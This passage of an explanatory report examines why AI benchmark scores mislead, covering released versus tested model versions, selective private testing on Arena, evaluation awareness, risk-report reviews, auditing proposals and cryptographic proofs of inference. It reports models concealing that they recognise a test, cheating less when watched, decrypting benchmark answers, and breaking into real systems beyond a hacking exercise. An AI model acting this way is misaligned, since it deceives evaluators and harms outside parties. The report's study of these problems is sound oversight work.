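- The computing power. ARC Prize, which had also tested the December version, said that every released tier of o3 was smaller.
- The problems. Epoch AI used a set of 290 problems and pointed out that OpenAI's score may have come from an earlier set of 180.

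The new problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A model that solved a quarter of the 180 problems solved 45, so if the later set includes those 180, the model would score about 15.5% even if it failed all 110 new problems. Chance can't explain the gap either, since the standard error of the difference is less than 4 points. Some of the drop must have come from the model or from how the testers ran it.

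ARC Prize's results are easier to interpret because it tested the preview and released versions of o3 on the same hidden set of puzzles. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview version scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, o3 returned no answer for 7 of the 100 puzzles, and these counted as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%.

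OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model accepted images as well as text, had extra training for chat and other products, and could not use as much computing power to answer. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model on it directly. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much each difference mattered.

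In the April test, o3 at high effort answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, with 82% accuracy. That is close to the preview's score, but it probably overstates o3's ability because the puzzles it answered tended to be easier. ARC Prize kept the score off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing.

ARC Prize's December score was probably correct, since it came from an outside tester that used secret questions and had no model to sell. But buyers could learn little from it about the o3 they would get four months later. Similarly, Epoch AI's 10% does not show that OpenAI's 25% was false, because the two scores may come from different versions of o3.

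### A version made for voters

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed questions, because visitors write their own prompts before they vote between two anonymous models. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their games. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

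where R_A and R_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place. Users were confused because they found it worse than some models ranked below it. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that users could not get. Dataconomy reports that Meta admitted promoting scores from a different version than the one available to developers.

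The votes were real, and more votes for the same entry would have confirmed its rank. People discovered the problem by trying the released model. Epoch AI's check, however, supported Meta's score for Maverick on GPQA Diamond, so one model name had both an accurate score and a misleading one.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The confirmation is still the developer's own claim, but Arena can check it after the release.

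### The best of 27

Meta also had many entries to choose from. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Arena data covering two million votes and 243 models, and collected about 5,800 more comparisons. In the run-up to Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Developers saw the results of private tests and did not have to publish them. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

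Suppose all 27 variants were equally good. They would still get slightly different scores, because each score is based on a limited number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 scores will be, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The average is 0.56 standard errors for the highest of two scores and 2.25 for the highest of 50.

To convert this into Arena points, treat each vote between evenly matched models as a coin toss. After n votes, the share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, each Arena point changes the share of wins by about 0.144 percentage points, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√n points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. This gives the average number of points that a developer gains by luck alone if it publishes only its best score:

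| Equally good entries | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A 22-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places on a leaderboard where many models have similar scores. When Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, the two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

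LMArena, the organisation that runs Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for these two scores overlap, so the gap is just noise. That is correct, since two identical models with about 1,000 votes each would often end up 17 points apart. But the objection does not resolve the complaint, because picking the best of several scores turns this kind of noise into an advantage.

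LMArena is more convincing on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different results for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of about 50 points from 20. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

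LMArena also argues that the gain disappears as new votes come in. If luck adds 22 points to a variant's score over its first 1,000 votes, 2,000 new votes cut the excess to about 7 points, and counting only the new votes removes it. The excess is therefore largest around the launch, when the score gets the most attention. Under its current policy, Arena marks scores as preliminary for models it tested before release until enough new votes arrive.

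Rerunning a benchmark with fixed questions removes only part of the luck in a score. If a developer picks the model variant that scores best on GPQA Diamond, that variant may have given better replies than usual on that run, or it may happen to suit those 198 questions. An outsider can remove the first kind of luck by rerunning the same questions, but needs new questions to remove the second.

Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, and new votes do not remove a real difference. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators consider private testing a legitimate way to find the variant that people prefer.

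However, a variant that Arena's voters prefer may not be better at other tasks. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of fixed questions in the style of Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. Even so, Maverick's case suggests that a company can do well in Arena's votes with a model that its users find disappointing.

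The two sides also disagree about whether private testing is fair to all developers. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from universities and believe that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena says that it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer may enter as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine variants. Open access would be fairer, but it would not remove the bias, and companies that can afford to build more variants would still benefit more from private testing.

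### What does a test through an API measure?

A score from an API test applies to whatever model the API served under that name during the test, with the settings the tester used. Readers who apply the score to today's product must assume that the developer has not changed the model since and that the product uses the same model in the same way. But a chat app may add its own instructions and tools and choose the reasoning effort for the user.

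Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by repeating a test at intervals, but they will miss small ones. For the model in Miller's example, with one run of GPQA Diamond each month, the score would have to change by about eight points to be distinguishable from chance. With sixteen runs each month, two points would be enough. The test would not detect a change that made the model worse only at something else, such as translation. A lower score might also come from a fault at the hosting company rather than a new model.

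Some services route requests, sending easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to a better one. Suppose the better model answers 90% of a set of science questions correctly and the cheap one 70%. If the service classifies exam questions as hard and sends them all to the better model, the test score is 90%. A user who asks the same questions in casual wording, and gets the cheap model half the time, will get correct answers 80% of the time. Other testers could reproduce the 90% every time, because the service would send their exam questions to the better model too.

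A product can also keep the same name when the model behind it changes. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that many papers gave the model only as "ChatGPT", so they had to guess which model had produced the results.

### Outside tests of old models

Independent tests take time to publish, so the tested model may be out of date by the time the results appear. To measure this, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 112,303 papers and pick out 18,574 that tested named models on tasks in areas such as medicine, law, education and coding.

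The researchers compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the September 2026 revision of the audit, which first came out in May, the median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common model in these papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

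The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with a rating, the median gap is 3.52 points.

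The 3.52 figure involves no guesswork because it comes from papers that give dates, but those papers are not typical. Only 28% of papers in medicine and 5% in coding give dates. The guesses about model names matter less. Gringras and Salahshoor counted plain "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and when they let the label depend on the date, the median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01. A language model extracted the data, and the search probably missed about 40% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked.

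A tested model's gap from the best model also differs from its gap from the models that people use. Many people use free or cheap models, so a test of a weaker model may be more relevant to them. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat the analysis with affordable models as the standard, but they lacked the historical prices.

Testing an older model does no harm if the paper is clear about it, but the researchers estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, not just the tested model. When the tested model had a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts reported whether it was on. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis may apply the result to a newer model with reasoning and web search. The researchers looked for, but did not find, evidence that papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones.

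Developers have the advantage on timeliness because their launch figures describe a model that people are just starting to use. An academic test may be independent and fully reproducible but still describe a model that most readers have stopped using.

### Models that recognise a test

Even when the tested model is the one on sale, it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research saw signs of it in GPT-5.5, and by late 2026 developers and outsiders were reporting it in many leading models.

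When models suspect they are being tested, they often do not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on what a model writes would therefore miss most cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

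Anthropic also looks for test awareness in its models' internal states. According to the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, so readers do not know whether the audit made it look safer or less safe than it is.

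Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outsider, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt also said the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days, and this comparison used a single task.

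OpenAI found the opposite bias. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model only that it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it the correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted the rate in the other. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

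Repeating a test reduces random error but not an error that is the same in every run. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of the tasks it classifies as real work and 7% of those it classifies as tests, and that it recognises a test 80% of the time. The expected result is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%, or 12.4%. More runs, even by many independent laboratories, would bring the average closer to 12.4% rather than to the 34% rate for work the model classifies as real.

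Publishing a test may make the problem worse, because models can learn to recognise it from their training data. Recognition can also affect tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the test's answers.

A better check is to change the signs that give the test away and see whether behaviour changes, as peralice did. But the model may treat an input as a possible test without being told it is one, so this check cannot show how it behaves otherwise. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is more direct, but for a closed model it requires records that outsiders rarely have. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, simulations of real use, and monitoring during real use.

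### What two simple rules would fix

A version identifier is an exact name for one fixed set of parameters. If developers had printed one next to every score, readers would have seen that there were two versions of o3 and that Maverick's Arena entry differed from the released model, though not how large the differences were. Developers would also have to report the settings, because part of o3's December performance came from computing power that customers could not buy.

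For an open-weight model, anyone can hash the downloaded files to confirm that two testers used the same ones. For a closed model, the identifier is reliable only if the developer keeps its promise not to change the model behind it. A service that routes requests among several models would have to report which one produced each reply. Academic papers that gave an identifier and a test date would still lag behind current models, but readers could see by how much. An identifier doesn't address test awareness, where a model behaves differently because it detects a test, since the tested model and the model on sale are already the same.

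Singh and colleagues ask Arena to publish all results permanently, including those of private variants, which would address selection. Readers could then compare the spread of a company's scores with their standard errors. If 27 scores varied no more than chance predicts, the winner's lead would not be evidence that it was better. If they varied much more, some variants were better at pleasing voters. LMArena answered that it has always published results only for publicly available models, and Arena still sends private results only to the developer.

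Such a rule would cover only entries that pass through an outside tester. A developer could still test 27 variants on a public benchmark itself and report the best result. Singh and colleagues also propose limiting private testing, for example to three variants at a time. If a developer entered only three equally good variants, with 1,000 votes each, it would gain about 9 points from luck on average, instead of 22.

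## Which claims cannot be checked from outside, and how could developers' statements be verified?

An exact version number next to a score helps only if outsiders can access that version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers models that the company has not released. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's report refers to two internal models. One is publicly known only as "Model 2", and nobody outside Anthropic can benchmark it without the company's consent.

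### Claims that need inside access

Outsiders can check an unreleased model's work if the work contains everything needed to verify it. For example, a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. But the proof does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much help it had, so readers must rely on the developer's word for the model's success rate.

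Some tests of released models need a version without the usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model ran without the cyber safeguards that come with general-release models such as Claude Fable 5. Anyone who gave Fable 5 the same exercise would largely be testing the safeguards. Letting everyone repeat the exercise would also be risky, because the institute had left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

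Tests on hazardous subjects have a similar problem even when the model is public. Readers who can't see the questions in a bioweapons test can't tell whether a low score means the model is harmless or the questions were badly chosen.

If a developer says its model never saw a benchmark's questions, outsiders can sometimes disprove the claim by getting the model to recite an answer, but they can't confirm it without the training data.

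Outsiders often have nothing to benchmark when a company makes claims about its internal monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page document, highlights an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. If the company had said during those months that the classifiers were working, it would have believed what it said, but the claim would have been false.

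Anthropic also missed an incident when it searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while preparing transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Without the outside request, the count might have stayed at three. The final count still depends partly on Claude, which reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage of the larger search.

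### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

METR has reviewed two parts of the August report. One concerns misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It argued, among other things, that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Outside tests could provide some evidence about the models' abilities. The rest of the argument depends on training records and on how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of the models.

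Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

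The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring and could not have known it.

The internal report was also the reviewers' only source, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could test Anthropic's reasoning but not its facts, so they would have been unlikely to notice if the report had misdescribed the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR says it made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

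METR soon got much better access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the other part of the report, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR drew on the private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

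How much a public statement tells readers can depend on its wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so a check for false statements would have passed it.

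The public saw little of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, but Anthropic had the most to gain from the redactions and also decided what to redact. METR kept the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't evaluate it.

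An outside evaluator's report can contain figures that the evaluator did not produce. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including first-party scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR discloses this, and also that Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

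METR's reviews can also lead a developer to correct its statements. METR (2026) published its original review of the research section of Anthropic's previous risk report alongside an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

### Auditing the developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning such arrangements into a profession. Auditors would verify leading developers' safety and security claims and judge the companies' practices against their own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models used only internally.

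Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers can tell how much an audit is worth:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for all leading AI systems. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system.
- AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company.
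- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less for granted. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out deception by the company on any matter of substance. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

No audit available today can therefore rule out deception by a determined developer. The risk is smaller for benchmark scores, because an auditor with access to the model can rerun the test. A claim that certain questions were never in the training data is much harder to audit, because the auditor has to trust that the developer handed over all the data.

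Depending on the level, auditors would need access to the model's internals, the training process, the company's staff, and records of its computer use and decisions. Some of this is sensitive, so a few auditors might read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions change, because a new model or a change in the surrounding software can make an audit out of date within days.

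Some of the proposal's supporters have an interest in its adoption. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, and the lead author works for AVERI, which promotes AI auditing. The proposal is also of limited use to buyers who compare models, because auditors would check an ordinary coding score only if it mattered to a claim about safety or security.

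Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, worry more about who controls outside assessment. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the leading developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. They fear that placing evaluators inside the companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do in September 2026, will make this control seem normal.

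Kalkar and colleagues also want each finding to apply only to the version, use and conditions that the evaluators examined. The same model may draft emails and screen job applicants, and a favourable finding about the first use should not carry over to the second. This would stop a developer from advertising a whole family of models as "verified" after an audit of one. It would also require many more audits, though they accept that a developer's own testing is sometimes enough for low-risk uses.

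Both proposals borrow from the auditing of company accounts, where the law gives auditors a standing that METR lacks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. These are good reasons for formal rules on independence, which Brundage and colleagues ask for along with a body to supervise the auditors. But the ties have not made METR's reviews worthless, since it published several conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

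The comparison with accounts fails in other ways. Accountants share rules about what counts as revenue, and can ask a bank to confirm a balance. AI auditors have no agreed rules for measuring how safe a model is, and few independent records to consult. A company's accounts also describe a past year, while a risk report predicts what a model will do in new situations. However, AI auditors can rerun a recent benchmark, which accountants can't do with a year's sales.

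### Proving a score with signatures and secure hardware

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust auditors. The easiest method is a signed log. The harness records every prompt, reply, setting and score in a file, and the tester hashes the file and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the tester signed this exact file. If the tester also lodges the hash with a public timestamping service, it can't later replace the log undetected.

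Signing a log takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing. It would make it easy to detect quiet edits to launch tables, like those OpenAI made for Astra. But a developer can still sign an invented log. A signature from the company that hosts the model would be stronger evidence, as long as that company is not also the developer.

Secure hardware provides stronger verification because an enclave can hash the model, the questions and the harness, run the test, and sign a statement that these three produced a particular score. Google DeepMind's pilot with AVERI showed that this adds little computing overhead. However, readers have to trust the chip's maker and the cloud company instead of the tester.

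*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. But the ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates, and outsiders can't assume it will in a dispute over a developer's claims. Ansari made the ratings alone, though a second person rated seven of the methods as a check and agreed on five.

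### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a computation was carried out correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. For a language model, those numbers are its parameters. The proof requires neither a trusted tester nor a trusted chip.

Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a company to commit to one model and then prove that each reply came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the figures for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters:

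1. The company computes a fingerprint of the parameters and publishes it. This takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and the fingerprint is a file of 6.5 megabytes.
2. A user sends a prompt, and the model replies.
3. The company's software goes through the calculation behind the reply and produces a proof that the fingerprinted model could have made it. One Nvidia H100 chip handles about 110 tokens per second.
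4. The user checks the proof against the fingerprint. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof takes up about 19 megabytes and the check takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

FlashProve's proofs need 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally, but they are far faster than the only earlier proof for the same model. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier proof took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

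At these speeds, proving the results of a short question-and-answer test is practical. If each question and reply in GPQA Diamond came to 1,024 tokens, one chip could produce all 198 proofs in about half an hour. They would fill 3.7 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take just under an hour. Reasoning models write much more, and at 10,000 tokens per question the proofs would take about five hours, if the speed held up for long replies. Agent tests would take much longer. A single attempt at one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, with the full budget of 100 million tokens, would take the chip ten and a half days.

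FlashProve's proofs cover a model's replies but not its benchmark score. To make the score verifiable, the tester also has to fix the questions and scoring rule in advance and publish every reply, so that anyone can mark the replies again. If the questions are secret, only their keeper can re-mark the replies, though the keeper could in principle add a zero-knowledge proof that the marking followed the rule.

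Even then, a developer could mislead people with valid proofs by running the test twenty times and publishing only the proofs from the best run. For the model in Miller's example, this would add about five points to its score on GPQA Diamond. An independent evaluator can prevent this by sending the questions itself and counting the first run. The proofs also do not cover the tools and files an agent works with, and they cannot show what was in the training data.

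A proof would not have exposed some of the most misleading scores either. IQuest-Coder-V1 did get 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, in an environment where it could read the answers, and a proof would have confirmed that score. The technology would have been more useful for Meta's Maverick. If Meta had published fingerprints of both versions, anyone could have seen that the model on Chatbot Arena was not the one it released.

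Users would also have to trust the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's developers wrote a slow reference version of the checker in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and the two versions agreed on every test. But the developers do not promise that their paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. The program that produces the proofs has no such formal backing. An error in that program should not get a false proof past a sound checker, but it could leak information about the parameters.

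### What the law requires

American law puts more duties on developers' statements about catastrophic risk than on their statements about performance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new leading model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks and how the developer manages them, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

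New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law requires developers to prove their coding scores. A false score on a test of bioweapons knowledge could violate SB 53 because it bears on catastrophic risk, but one on SWE-bench Verified normally would not.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, but these audits also deal with catastrophic risk. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, creates an official status for verification organisations but doesn't require any developer to hire one, as Kalkar and colleagues note. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, licensed organisations would assess large developers every six months, again for catastrophic risk.

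Of these rules, only the general ban on deceptive business practices clearly covers an ordinary benchmark score. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before advertising them. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate.

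An invented score would be a clear violation. The FTC would find it much harder to bring a case over a score that is accurate but depends on an unusually favourable scaffold, or over a table that leaves out the tests a model did badly on, because it would have to show that the overall impression misled customers. The ban also doesn't require developers to publish their settings or let anyone rerun a test, and the FTC usually acts only after customers have seen the claim. To show that a score is misleading, the FTC needs a more reliable figure to compare it with. In Workado's case, independent testing provided that figure, putting the detector's accuracy on general text at 53%.

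## Does independent replication change what people believe about a model?

Independent testing gave the FTC a figure to use against Workado. Most readers of a benchmark score aren't bringing a legal case, so a rerun helps them only if it changes what they believe about the model. One can calculate how much it should change their beliefs, but there is little direct evidence of how much it does for AI models. Dave and colleagues simulated the market for evaluations partly because experimental data is not always available. The closest substitutes are two small interview studies, experiments with imaginary AI products, and research on how psychologists treat replications in their own field.

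### How far should a rerun move a reader?

Take an invented case. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's score is 5 points too high, and an 80% chance that it is accurate. An outsider runs the same test with the same settings and gets a score 1 point lower. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 3 points. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer in four steps:

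1. Turn the 20% into odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
2. Work out how well each possibility predicts a 1-point gap. An accurate score predicts a gap of 0, which gives exp(−1² / (2 × 3²)) = 0.946. An inflated score predicts a gap of 5, which gives exp(−(1 − 5)² / (2 × 3²)) = 0.411.
3. Multiply the odds by the ratio of the two: 0.25 × 0.411 / 0.946 = 0.109.
4. Turn the odds back into a probability: 0.109 / 1.109 = 9.8%.

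The rerun has only halved the reader's suspicion. If the standard error is 1 point, the ratio in the third step falls to 0.00055, and the chance of inflation drops to about 0.01%. Other gaps give these results:

| Outside score is lower by | Chance of inflation, standard error 3 | Chance of inflation, standard error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2.5 points | 20% | 20% |
| 4 points | 37% | 99.8% |
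| 5 points | 50% | over 99.99% |

A gap of 2.5 points is halfway between the two predictions, so it tells the reader nothing, however precise the runs are.

An outside evaluator can't always make the comparison with a developer's score more precise just by running the test more times. For the model in Miller's example, the difference between the two scores on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 3 points if each side runs the test twice, and about 1 point if each side runs it sixteen times. If the developer ran it only once, the standard error is still about 3 points after sixteen outside runs, because most of the remaining noise is in the developer's score.

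The reader's starting point matters too. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan argues that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, even when the headline built on them is misleading. A reader who agrees might start with a 2% probability that the claim is wrong, and the less precise rerun would lower that to 0.9%. A sceptic who starts at 50% would end at 30%.

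The calculation also assumes that the developer and the outside testers used the same settings. On SWE-bench Verified, outsiders' scores were usually several points below the developers', probably because their setups differed. Suppose the reader expects a 5-point gap from an honest developer and a 10-point gap from one that has inflated its score by 5 points. With a standard error of 3, an observed gap of 5 points lowers the chance of inflation from 20% to 6%. With matched settings, the same gap would have raised it to 50%. Readers who don't know the settings can't tell which calculation applies.

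The rerun doesn't help a reader judge whether the model is contaminated. Contamination raises the reported score and the rerun score equally, so the expected gap between them is the same whether or not the model is contaminated. The ratio in the third step is therefore 1, and a reader who thought there was a 20% chance of contamination before the rerun should still think so afterwards.

### Do experts change their minds enough?

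Psychology offers useful evidence because researchers there have repeated many well-known experiments and often failed to get the original result. McDiarmid et al. (2021) tracked the opinions of 1,096 psychologists, who read summaries of published findings that other laboratories were about to test again and estimated the chance that each effect was real and more than trivial. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates. Their estimates changed substantially, but by less than McDiarmid et al. calculated they should have, given each person's earlier estimate and the new data.

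| | Before | After | What the calculation recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication should lower confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Replication should raise confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction, but not by enough. They made about 60% of the recommended change after bad news and about 40% after good news. If the reader in the invented case responded to the more precise rerun the same way, their confidence in the developer's score would rise from 80% to about 88%, when it should rise to 99.99%.

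Psychologists with a personal stake in a finding lowered their confidence more than others did when the replication went against it, so stubbornness does not seem to explain the shortfall. Doubts about the replications explain only part of it, because even people who gave a replication's methods the best possible rating lowered their confidence only to 17%, when the calculation gave 4%.

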